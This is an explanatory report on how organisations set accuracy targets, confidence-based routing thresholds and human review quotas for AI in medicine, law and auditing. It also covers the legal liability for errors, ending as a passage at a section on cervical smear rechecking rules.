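# Accuracy targets, human review and liability for AI in high-stakes professional work

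## Why some professional work tolerates almost no error, and who answers for mistakes

In selective automation, software completes the cases it is likely to get right, and qualified people handle the rest. Hospitals use it for scans and patient records, billing departments for the codes that tell an insurer what treatment a patient received, law firms for the documents they must search for a lawsuit, and consultancies for parts of their reports.

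Before putting an AI system to use, its operator has to choose an accuracy target, which is the share of finished work that must be correct. A shop can tolerate software that mislabels one product photograph in fifty, but a laboratory that mislabelled one biopsy in fifty would soon have to close. The right target depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it, since an organisation will pay for checking mainly to avoid its own losses.

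### What makes an error intolerable

Money is the obvious measure of how serious an error is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a framework for judging software that reads invoices and bank statements. The usual scores count wrong characters, so a wrong letter in a paragraph of prose counts about the same as a change from 1,250.00 to 12,500.00, even though the latter makes a payment ten times too large. How a fact is used matters as much as its type. A misread date does modest harm in a search index but great harm when it sets a filing deadline.

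Average accuracy scores can hide critical errors. Lonkar proves that for any weighted average, one system can score higher than another yet be worse on the one thing that must not fail. If payment amounts carry a tenth of the weight, a system that gets every amount wrong and everything else right scores 90%, beating a system that is 85% accurate on every item, including amounts. Lonkar proposes a separate maximum error rate for each critical kind of fact, so that accuracy elsewhere cannot offset these errors.

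Errors also differ in whether they can be undone and how easily they are noticed. A supplier can return an overpayment, but a patient whose cancer treatment starts a year late cannot recover the lost time. Errors that go unnoticed are often worse. Adding up the line items reveals a wrong invoice total, but a scan with a missed tumour is filed as healthy, with nothing to indicate the mistake. The missed tumour is a false negative, a case that someone should have flagged, treated or disclosed but did not. Lonkar says organisations should count reversibility and detectability as part of the loss, along with severity.

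The last consideration is that a fault in software can recur in every similar case until somebody finds it, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes are scattered. *Mind the Gap* (McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's paper on AI in professional services, gives the example of a will drafted in 2026 whose error may surface only many years later. If a firm handles 500 cases a day and a fault spoils one in a hundred, it will have five bad cases if it finds the fault on the first evening and 1,250 if it finds it after 250 working days.

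### When a human check pays for itself

These considerations feed into a simple rule. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the cost of an error, r the cost of a human review, and h the reviewer's own error rate, meaning the chance that the case is still wrong after the review. Releasing the output unchecked costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs r + hL. Review is cheaper when pL is greater than r + hL, and dividing through by L gives the break-even rule:

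p > r/L + h

Take a review that costs $20 and an error that costs $100,000. With a perfect reviewer the break-even is 20/100,000, or 0.02%, so it pays to check any output with more than a one-in-5,000 chance of being wrong. With a reviewer who errs 1% of the time, the break-even jumps to 1.02%. The average costs per case show why:

| Chance the output is wrong | Release it unchecked | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who errs 1% of the time |
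|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 | $20 | $1,020 |
| 0.5% | $500 | $20 | $1,020 |
| 2% | $2,000 | $20 | $1,020 |

At these stakes, almost all of the 1.02% comes from the reviewer's mistakes rather than the fee, and raising L to $10 million would only lower it to about 1.0002%. If an error costs only $15, a $20 review is never worth buying, however unreliable the software is.

Lonkar derives the same rule in terms of the chance that the output is right. The rule comes from a result that C. K. Chow published in 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates: if declining to answer is a fifth as bad as answering wrongly, a classifier should answer only when its answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the matching rule to human review. A 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that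 costs 20% of the loss at stake, but not one that costs 40%. Both versions leave out the reviewer's own errors, and the worked example shows how much that omission can change the answer.

The rule treats h as a fixed number, which suits a reviewer who redoes the case from scratch and replaces the software's answer. Many reviewers instead look over the software's output, leave correct answers alone and catch some of the wrong ones. If such a reviewer misses 30% of the errors and introduces none, the chance of an error after review is 0.3p, and with the same $20 and $100,000 the break-even is about 0.03%. This reviewer can be worth paying for on far more cases than one with a flat error rate of 1%, because the second reviewer introduces errors into work that was right. Lonkar therefore wants organisations to measure separately how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and how often they "correct"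 right ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, raises the first rate, and measured catch rates vary widely between tasks.

The loss from an error, L, can also depend on which way the software errs. Missing a stroke may cost $100,000 or far more, while wrongly reporting one may lead to a further scan costing $1,000. If a perfect review costs $20, the break-even error rate is 0.02% for a "no stroke" answer and 2% for a "stroke" answer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes the general point that a single threshold cannot account for such a difference.

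### How often professionals err without software

The human error rate in the rule is seldom close to zero. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) multiplied rates of missed and late diagnosis from clinical studies by the number of Americans who get each disease, based on incidence data from 2012 to 2014. Doctors missed or were late to diagnose 11.1% of dangerous vascular events, infections and cancers, and 4.4% of all patients with these diseases suffered serious harm as a result. Extrapolating to all diseases, the researchers estimated 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

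The 11.1% covers only people who had one of these diseases, so it is not the share of all diagnoses that are wrong, and it leaves out healthy people whom a doctor declared ill. It is also an average across diseases with very different error rates. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error* puts the rate at 1.5% for heart attack and 62% for spinal abscess. In a smaller and more recent study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 patients admitted to Swiss hospitals in 2022 and found a diagnostic error in 52 of them, or 15%, which is broadly similar. Forty-three of the 52 came to some harm. The two doctors who read the records disagreed at first about 48 of the patients, so the count of errors depends on judgement.

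Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled studies of clerical error from 1978 to 2008 in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. People who copied facts out of medical records got 6.57% of the data fields wrong. People who typed data in once got 0.29% wrong, and the figure fell to 0.14% when two people typed the same data independently and a third settled the differences. The studies are old and their results vary widely, but the gap between finding a fact in a messy record and typing one from a form is too large to be noise. Under the break-even rule, if a person with a 6.57% error rate abstracts a record afresh and their answers simply replace the software's, errors become more likely in every field where the software's chance of error is below 6.57%.

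### Checking every output, or only the doubtful ones

A qualified person can serve as a human backstop in two basic ways, by checking every output before anyone relies on it or by deciding the cases the software passes on. McNerlin and colleagues describe the first as the usual arrangement in professional firms, where a suitably qualified person signs off the work. Checking everything costs r on every case, including the many where the break-even rule would call for no review. The cost can exceed r, since checking a fluent but unreliable text may take longer than writing one from scratch. McNerlin and colleagues also expect that as output grows and the number of reviewers does not, reviewers will come to approve work without properly checking it.

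In the other arrangement, people see only the cases that the software defers, or passes to a human to decide. The software gives each output a confidence score, which indicates how likely the output is to be right. The organisation sets a routing threshold, and any case that scores below it goes to a person. The share of cases that the software completes without human review is its coverage. If coverage is 80%, the software gets 0.5% of its cases wrong, and people get 2% of the other cases wrong, which tend to be the hard ones, then 0.8% of all the finished work is wrong. That meets a 99% accuracy target but not a 99.5% one.

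Raising the routing threshold sends as many cases or more to people, but it reduces errors among the cases the software keeps only if the score tracks those errors. Lonkar warns that a score can be reliable for single words but a poor guide to whether a whole document is right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that an organisation with limited review capacity should start with the cases that have the largest expected saving, and that each further review then saves less than the one before.

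Deferral fails when the system is confident but wrong, because no person sees the mistake before it takes effect. Organisations look for these mistakes with sampling audits, in which people check a random sample of outputs to estimate the overall error rate. Lonkar calculates that an auditor must check about 2,995 independent items and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. The number needed is often higher in practice because some items are not independent. For example, one odd template can cause errors in every invoice from the same supplier.

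Checking everything makes sense when even the software's most confident outputs have an error risk above the break-even, the level at which review is worth its cost, or when the law requires a professional's signature. Otherwise, it is better to send only the less certain outputs to a reviewer. The break-even depends on L, the loss from an uncaught error, and an organisation that counts only its own losses will set L lower than its patients or clients would. If L is $1,000 instead of $100,000, the break-even for a perfect reviewer rises from 0.02% to 2%, so outputs up to a hundred times as likely to be wrong can go unreviewed. Liability is the main way to make whoever decides how much to check bear the losses that fall on others.

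### Who answers for a mistake

Courts expect professionals to take reasonable care, not to be right every time. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same circumstances. English courts judge doctors by the test from the Bolam case. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a doctor meets it if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. American courts have traditionally looked to customary practice. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many judges follow, moved its standard towards "reasonable medical care", which lets a jury find a common practice negligent. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, caution that many courts will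 keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

An accuracy target covers a whole batch of work, while a standard of care applies to what somebody did in one case. A hospital can meet a 99.5% accuracy target and still lose a negligence claim over one of the cases the tool got wrong, for instance if nobody had checked that the tool suited that kind of patient. A wrong output can also injure a patient without anyone having been careless.

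*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor who declines to follow a tool with a better record than the average physician is not automatically negligent, because reasonableness depends on what a human could understand and act on at the time. But ignoring good software carries some risk. In a July 2026 legal statement on AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that works on how English law applies to new technology, gives the example of a radiologist who could face criticism for not using an effective cancer-detection tool.

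Few AI cases have reached the courts, so that statement is the best available guide to English law, though it does not bind judges. Most of its categories have counterparts in other countries, but the details differ.

A client or patient who sues a professional for negligence has to prove that the professional owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused the harm. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, list the likely accusations: the professional used an unsuitable model, never tested it, failed to validate its output, or failed to use AI where a competent colleague would have. Software makers can also be sued for negligence. Whittaker, who served in the expert group behind the taskforce's statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is a likely defendant, but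 the maker of a general-purpose model mostly is not, at least for uses it could not foresee. Clyde & Co point out that a negligence claim against a clinician fails if the clinician acted reasonably in relying on a tool that was wrong, because the clinician did not breach the duty of care.

An employer is liable for its staff's negligence whether or not it was itself at fault. This vicarious liability lets a patient sue the hospital as well as the doctor. It does not extend to software as such, because AI is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong for which an employer would be liable. Some duties, however, stay with the organisation whoever or whatever does the work, such as a hospital's duty to its patients or an employer's duty to its workers. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that an organisation with such a non-delegable duty is likely to be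 liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. For hospital patients, this closes much of the gap in negligence law. The hospital can then try to recover the money from the developer under its contract or through a statutory claim for contribution.

Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue for breach of it, as when a client sues its consultancy or a hospital sues its software supplier. Whether there is a breach depends on what they agreed. Hughes-Williams and Brain note that a contract may promise a particular result, such as an accuracy threshold. A supplier that promises 99% accuracy and delivers 97% is in breach, however careful it was. The parties can also cap how much either may recover, or add an indemnity, which is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses.

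Product liability lets an injured person sue the manufacturer of a defective product. This liability is strict, so the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. Applying it to AI is difficult because the law may not treat every AI system as a product. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, but a chatbot that a clinician consults might not. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, plans to review the definition of a product, and a new European Union directive already includes software.

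Penalties and professional discipline work differently, because they can apply even when nobody has suffered a loss, and any money paid need not go to a victim. A court can order a lawyer to pay costs or find the lawyer in contempt, and a regulator can restrict or end a career. This has begun to happen over AI in medicine as well as law. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 report by Daniel Sokol that Britain's General Medical Council has received referrals about doctors who misused AI. Sokol also reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

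Under all of these routes, professionals normally keep their duty when they hand a task to software. Software cannot take over the duty a professional accepted when the client engaged them, because the law does not recognise software as something that can owe a duty or pay damages. McNerlin and colleagues compare AI to any other tool, in that whoever delegates a task to it remains responsible for what it produces. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that in *Cork v Smith*, where lawyers had relied on an insolvency rule that an AI invented, the High Court judge held that lawyers "cannot outsource the process of legal research".

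Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2025). They may still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

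## Auditing patient records: choosing which cases a human must check

Hospitals audit old patient records to find out whether care went wrong. An auditor might ask whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer, the auditor must find the patient's usual level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail) and the time of the scan, follow the later blood tests, check that the patient was not already on dialysis, and apply the official definition of kidney injury. The work is slow and needs only the record, so it is a good candidate for selective automation.

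*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of audit to work out how much human review an AI system needs to meet a given accuracy target. It tested 16 systems on 750 cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of audit questions that many of the same researchers built. Each system could search the patient's record and had to answer "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", cite its evidence and give its confidence as a percentage. An answer counted as right if it matched the reference answer, including when that answer was "lack of data".

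Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells human data services and stands to gain if customers conclude that AI needs a lot of human checking. But the published tables are detailed enough for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic, and the method doesn't depend on who uses it.

### From a target to a routing threshold

The procedure starts with past cases that already have a correct answer on file. The researchers split the 750 cases at random into two halves of 375 and used one half to choose a routing threshold. For every possible threshold they calculated the coverage and the error rate among the accepted cases, meaning those that score at or above the threshold and go out without review. Then they added the mistakes of the human reviewers. If c is the coverage, e the error rate among accepted cases and h the reviewers' error rate:

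overall error = ce + (1 − c)h

The software runs on every case before anyone decides whether to review it, so the cost varies only with the number of reviews. The cheapest policy is therefore the one with the highest coverage that still meets the target. But a threshold that does well on the 375 cases used to choose it does so partly by chance, and will tend to do worse on others. To allow for this, the researchers required each threshold to beat the target by five percentage points on those 375 cases.

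The researchers then froze the threshold and applied it to the other 375 cases. A policy passed only if the lower limit for its accuracy, calculated at 95% confidence, reached the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies passed with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, working alone, got 72.5% of the first half of the cases right, short of a 76% target. With the chosen threshold, 111 of the 375 held-out cases (29.6%) went to people. The model got about 84% of the other 264 right, and the researchers assumed that people would get 90% of theirs right. The overall error is therefore 0.704 × 16.3% + 0.296 × 10%, or 14.4%, for an accuracy of 85.6%. The lower limit was 82.6%, well above the target, so the policy passed.

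OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate on its own, at 72.8%, but it needed human review of 39.2% of cases to pass at the same target, a third more than Sonnet 5. The difference came from the confidence scores. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right answer has the higher score about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60% for GPT-5.4, where chance would give 50%. If the researchers had picked cases for review at random, either system would have needed roughly 48% review. GPT-5.4's scores reduced that work by about a fifth and Sonnet 5's by about two-fifths.

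An auditor can see the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases accepted, and error by plotting one against the other. This involves sorting the outputs from most to least confident, then measuring the error rate among accepted cases as more are accepted. At full coverage, this is the system's ordinary error rate. The error rate should fall as coverage shrinks, unless the confidence score is useless, in which case it stays flat. Sonnet 5's error fell from 27.5% at full coverage to 16.3% at half coverage, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 27.2% to 20.8%.

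Other tasks give steeper curves. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test on 1,218 prompts in which the model got 7.3% of all its answers wrong, 2.6% of its most confident 80%, and none of its most confident 35%. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, used software to assign 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, a step towards deciding which treatments an insurer should approve in advance. The software got 65% of all the stays wrong but only 1.4% of those above the strictest confidence threshold. Only 0.9% of stays met that threshold, so people would still have had to handle the rest.

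A score also has to take enough different values to give a useful choice of thresholds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values across all its audits. None of the possible thresholds met the 76% target with its margin, so the system passed only because a person reviewed every case. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best-ordered scores of all 16 systems but still needed human review for 61.9% of cases, because the nearest workable threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

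### What a higher target costs

Review grows quickly as the target rises. The table shows the share of held-out cases that went to people for five of the 16 systems:

| System | Accuracy alone | 71% target | 76% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5% (failed) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
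| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 1.1% (failed) | 10.9% (failed) | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

GLM-5.2's result shows why the held-out test matters. With 10.9% of cases reviewed, its estimated accuracy was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower limit was 72.5%, below it. Better reviewers could not have made up the difference, because they would still have seen too few of the cases.

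At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of the cases, in large part because of how the study was set up. The five-point margin raises the 85% target to 90%, which is also the reviewers' assumed accuracy. Software can then keep cases only if it gets at least 90% of them right, and Chatrath and colleagues found that no system did so at any level of coverage.

For the same reason, no policy in the study can exceed 90% accuracy. People would get 90% of the audits right if they did them all, and each batch left to the software lowers the average. The target sets how much accuracy the hospital will give up to save labour.

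The researchers assumed the 90% reviewer accuracy, because no clinician reviewed the cases that the policies would have deferred, and they reran the procedure with other values. Averaged over all systems and targets, the share of cases needing review was 39% with perfect reviewers, 53% with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, and 76% with reviewers who are right 80% of the time. The researchers also calculated the minimum accuracy on deferred cases that reviewers need for a policy to work. At the 76% target, that minimum is 67.7% for Sonnet 5's policy and 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. A hospital could test its own staff against such a figure, but it should use deferred cases, because these may be harder than average for people too.

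The results also depend on what counts as a correct audit. About 22% of the runs had a serious fault in how the system reached its answer, even if the answer was right. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review rate from 53% to 70%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5's review rate rose from 29.6% to 41.6%, and two more Gemini systems could meet that target only with full review. A hospital that may have to defend an audit later, for example in court, has good reason to use the stricter definition.

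All of these targets are far from near-zero error. A 76% target allows 240 wrong answers in every 1,000, and a 99.9% target allows one. The study offers a useful method for choosing a threshold, but it does not support letting these systems audit records unsupervised. More accurate software would improve the curves, but software and reviewers together could do better than reviewers alone only if the software outperformed the reviewers on the cases it handles itself.

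### How many cases it takes to prove a low error rate

Suppose a hospital checks n accepted cases and finds no errors. If the cases are independent and the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

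| Cases checked, with no errors | Upper limit for the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 375 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if a system got all 375 held-out audits right, the test would therefore show only that its error rate was below 0.8%, which is not enough to establish 99.9% accuracy. Lonkar's figure of 2,995 for sampling audits comes from the rule in the last row. That rule assumes no errors, and a single error raises the number of cases needed for a 0.1% limit to about 4,700.

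The test cases must be ones the software would accept, which makes a strict threshold hard to test. Doku's strictest threshold accepted about 90 stays. Even with no errors in 90 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 3.3%, and collecting 3,000 such cases would take more than 330,000 hospital stays. Someone must then establish the correct answer for each case. If one in a hundred of those reference answers is wrong, they can't confirm an error rate of one in a thousand.

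The hospital must also fix the threshold before it looks at the results. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, the most confident 35% of answers, 427 in all, contained no errors. That threshold was chosen from the finished curve, and anyone who looks for an error-free stretch at the top of a curve will often find one by luck. The result therefore doesn't establish the error rate below 0.7% that it seems to show, but it would be better evidence if the same threshold also produced no errors on new cases.

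### What calibration and conformal methods guarantee

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so nine in ten answers with a score of 90% should be correct. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition, in which the score within each group of cases equals the average probability of the answer in that group. The choice of groups matters because a score can be calibrated over all patients together but much too high or too low for some of them.

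In the clinical audits, "yes" and "no" answers both had an average confidence of 89% across the 16 systems, but the "yes" answers were right 86% of the time and the "no" answers only 66%. Anyone who relied on these scores would have trusted the "no" answers far too much. In an audit that looks for injuries, a wrong "no" can mean a missed injury.

The type of answer can therefore help with routing. When Chatrath and colleagues sent every "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" answer to a person, whatever its score, the average share reviewed fell slightly, from 53% to 49%, because those answers were wrong about half the time. They had expected this to waste reviews, and they warn that the result depends on how reliable such answers happened to be in one set of cases.

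Reviewers can choose a threshold by testing it on past cases even if the scores aren't calibrated, as long as the scores put the cases in a useful order. The break-even rule from the previous section needs calibrated scores because it uses the actual chance of an error. Even perfectly calibrated scores may not help in deciding which answers to check. If software gave every answer a score of 72.5% and was right 72.5% of the time, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish one answer from another.

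The best choice also depends on the reviewer. If every error is equally bad and review takes no time or money, a case should go to a person when the person is more likely to be right than the software. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a routing system must be calibrated finely enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the software is better. This is harder when people use information the software doesn't have. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may know why a test result looks odd, but a router with access only to the record cannot identify this as a case where the doctor would do better.

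Doku gives a quick test of whether a threshold will work. Raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the accepted cases if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the cases scored above it combined. For the hospital stays, accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest band to 36%, 65%, 86% and 94% in the bands above. If the fourth band had been more accurate than the fifth, a stricter threshold would have rejected more accurate answers and kept less accurate ones.

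Conformal methods go further and offer a guarantee that holds however the software works inside. They choose a cut-off using cases whose correct answers are known. In the standard form, the software returns a set of possible answers, such as "yes or medically ambiguous", and the set contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases on average.

The standard guarantee doesn't quite fit routing, because it covers all cases together. A hospital that releases accepted cases unchecked needs a limit on the error rate among those cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that this rate is harder to control, since the number of accepted cases varies with the sample. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) adds that the classical ways of setting an acceptance threshold do not generally control this rate without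 assumptions about the data.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tests a method for setting the threshold a case must pass to be accepted without human review. The method starts from the strictest threshold and calculates an upper limit for the error rate among the past cases that pass. If the limit is within the target, it moves to the next lower threshold, and it stops at the first failure. The hospital uses the lowest threshold that met the target. In Kotte's tests, the chance that the true error rate among accepted cases exceeds the target is then at most 10%, provided that the past cases are independent and future ones come from the same population. This guarantee applies to the accepted cases as a group, not to any one patient.

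At strict targets, the choice of formula for the upper limit greatly affects how many cases are needed. The simplest one that Kotte uses, Hoeffding's bound, adds a margin that shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. Even with no errors, it would need about 1.5 million accepted cases to certify a 0.1% error rate. A tighter formula that accounts for how much the results vary would need about 7,000. The 3/n rule needs fewer still because it uses the fact that each answer is either right or wrong.

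Kotte also gives a formula for the minimum share of cases that must go to a person. If the software's overall error rate is μ and the target for accepted cases is a lower rate α, that minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). Sonnet 5 got 27.5% of the audits wrong, so reaching an error rate of 0.1% among accepted cases would mean sending at least 27.4% to a person. That would be enough only if every wrong answer scored below every right one. With real scores the share is much larger, and often no threshold works. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, task, score and target. At error targets below 20%, the best method could certify only 80 of them.

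### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the software's overall error rate was above the target. The error rate among accepted cases then missed the target in 14 of 16 trials. A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in missed the target just as often, although it cut the failure rate from 60% to 4% when the cases changed gradually. A stricter monitor rightly certified none of the 16 trials, but it received the correct answer to every case, and a hospital that had those answers would not need the software.

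Doku's experiments with film ratings suggest why a confidence score can fail in this way. The score was based on how many past ratings the software had for a user or a film. For new users, dropping the least certain predictions reduced the average error at every step. When the software predicted later ratings from earlier ones, dropping the least certain 10% helped a little, but dropping 25% made the average error higher than with no filtering. The score measured how much data the software had about people's old tastes, so it was a poor guide to whether those tastes had changed. Training five versions of the model and treating disagreement between them as a warning worked better, though the improvement was not perfectly steady.

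Hospital records can change in the same way. If a hospital moves scan times to a different field, or its laboratory starts reporting creatinine in other units, the software may make more errors with no drop in its scores. Chatrath and colleagues therefore treat a pass as valid only for a particular version of the software, tools and patient population, and require the cases to be run again after a material change to any of these. They don't specify how a hospital should notice that its patients have changed, but regular sampling audits are the obvious way.

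### How well the human backstop performs

So far the reviewers' accuracy has been an assumption. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured how it changes when software defers. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of these, so the clinicians had to make three separate decisions for each patient.

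Each clinician read nine descriptions based on real patients. At least four physicians had gone through each patient's records to settle the correct diagnosis. The clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. In the other six, a model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three diseases. A random 125 of the clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw a message in place of the scores most likely to mislead them, telling them that the model deferred to them. The researchers then compared decisions about the diseases for which the model was usually wrong:

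| What the clinician saw | Decisions correct | Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | Unneeded treatments given (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong AI predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The fall from 62% to 50% is automation bias. These clinicians had all the information they needed to overrule the model, yet they were less accurate than if they had never seen its answer. A human reviewer who reads the software's answer before forming a view runs the same risk on every case the software gets wrong.

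Deferral removed only part of the harm. Unneeded treatments returned to about their original level, but missed treatments did not. Out of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 when working without AI and 42 when told that the model had deferred. This rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy, from 62% to 55%, was not. A hospital that tracked only accuracy could easily overlook the change. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

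It isn't clear why a message with no medical content should make clinicians treat less. Everyone in that group had to confirm, before continuing, that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the disease. Some may still have read it as a sign that the disease was absent. Or they may have thought more readily of the diseases with a visible score and overlooked the rest. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, false negatives rose from 30% to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 who had, they rose only from 35% to 37%. That suggests training might help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the subgroups properly.

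The main result also calls for caution, because the clinicians were answering an online survey with no patient at risk and might take more care at work. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the gap. However, tired clinicians would probably also have given more unneeded treatments, and those in the deferral group did not.

The study probably also makes deferral look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. No real confidence score is that accurate, so in a working hospital some wrong predictions would stay on the screen. Clinicians would be subject to automation bias on those cases and would make more false-negative errors on the deferred ones.

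These findings challenge the usual way of testing deferral, which assumes that people are as accurate on cases the software defers to them as they are without AI. They also make the 90% reviewer accuracy assumed in the clinical-audit study look optimistic. Sonnet 5's policy needed reviewers who were right at least 67.7% of the time. On decisions that were hard for the software, Jabbour's clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 55% after a deferral. These numbers don't carry over directly, because choosing an urgent treatment from a short description is different from auditing a record without time pressure. But a hospital should measure its reviewers' accuracy when they can see the deferral message, and count missed cases separately from false alarms.

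### Adding up the errors

Reviewers' mistakes make up a larger share of the total as software gets better. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records to audit. The software completes 8,000 of them with an error rate of 0.5%, and people review the other 2,000 with an error rate of 4%:

8,000 × 0.5% + 2,000 × 4% = 40 + 80 = 120 errors

The overall error rate is 1.2%, so the hospital misses a 99% target even though the software is 99.5% accurate on the cases it keeps. People handle a fifth of the records and make two-thirds of the mistakes. Perfect software would still leave the 80 errors that people make. A sampling audit of only the software's output would show an error rate of 0.5% and miss those errors.

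Sending more records to human reviewers after a bad result would not reduce the number of errors here. Reviewers get 4% of records wrong, so they would make 40 new errors in another 1,000 records, as many as the software makes in all 8,000. The total would stay at 120 even if those 1,000 records contained all of the software's mistakes, and it would rise to 140 if they contained half of them.

Halving the reviewers' error rate to 2% would reduce errors more, bringing the total down to 80 and meeting the 99% target. An organization could try to do this by having two people review each deferred record independently and a third settle any disagreement. That arrangement roughly halved the errors in the data-entry studies that Garza and colleagues pooled. Here it would require at least 2,000 extra reviews, and the gain would be smaller if both reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

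## Cervical smear screening: legal quotas for human rechecking

For more than thirty years, US law has set how much Pap smear screening people must recheck. A doctor scrapes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, who is trained to recognise abnormal cells but is not a doctor, then reads the slide under a microscope. A pathologist also examines any slide that looks suspicious. The laboratory reports the rest as negative, and nobody looks at most of them again. The test prevents cancer by finding abnormal cells early enough to treat, so missing them can lead to an untreated cancer.

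A slide can hold 300,000 cells, of which perhaps a dozen are abnormal. Paxton (2015), reporting for a pathologists' magazine, puts the usual reading time at about five minutes, which is too short for anyone to study every cell.

### The laboratories of the 1980s and the rules that followed

Marshall Austin, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, traces the rules to a few commercial laboratories that sold smear tests to doctors' offices for almost nothing to win the offices' other business, and pushed cytotechnologists to read far too many slides. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), and the detailed regulations followed in 1992.

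Under those regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and a full load must take at least eight hours, an average of just under five minutes a slide. Because 100 is a maximum rather than a target, a supervisor must also set a personal limit for each reader and reconsider it every six months. In New York, the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) would set a stricter cap of 80 gynaecological slides.

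The second quota requires a senior cytotechnologist or supervisor to recheck the slides from at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists called negative. When a woman turns out to have a high-grade lesion, meaning advanced precancerous changes in the cells, the laboratory must also re-read her negative smears from the previous five years.

### How a zero-error standard arose

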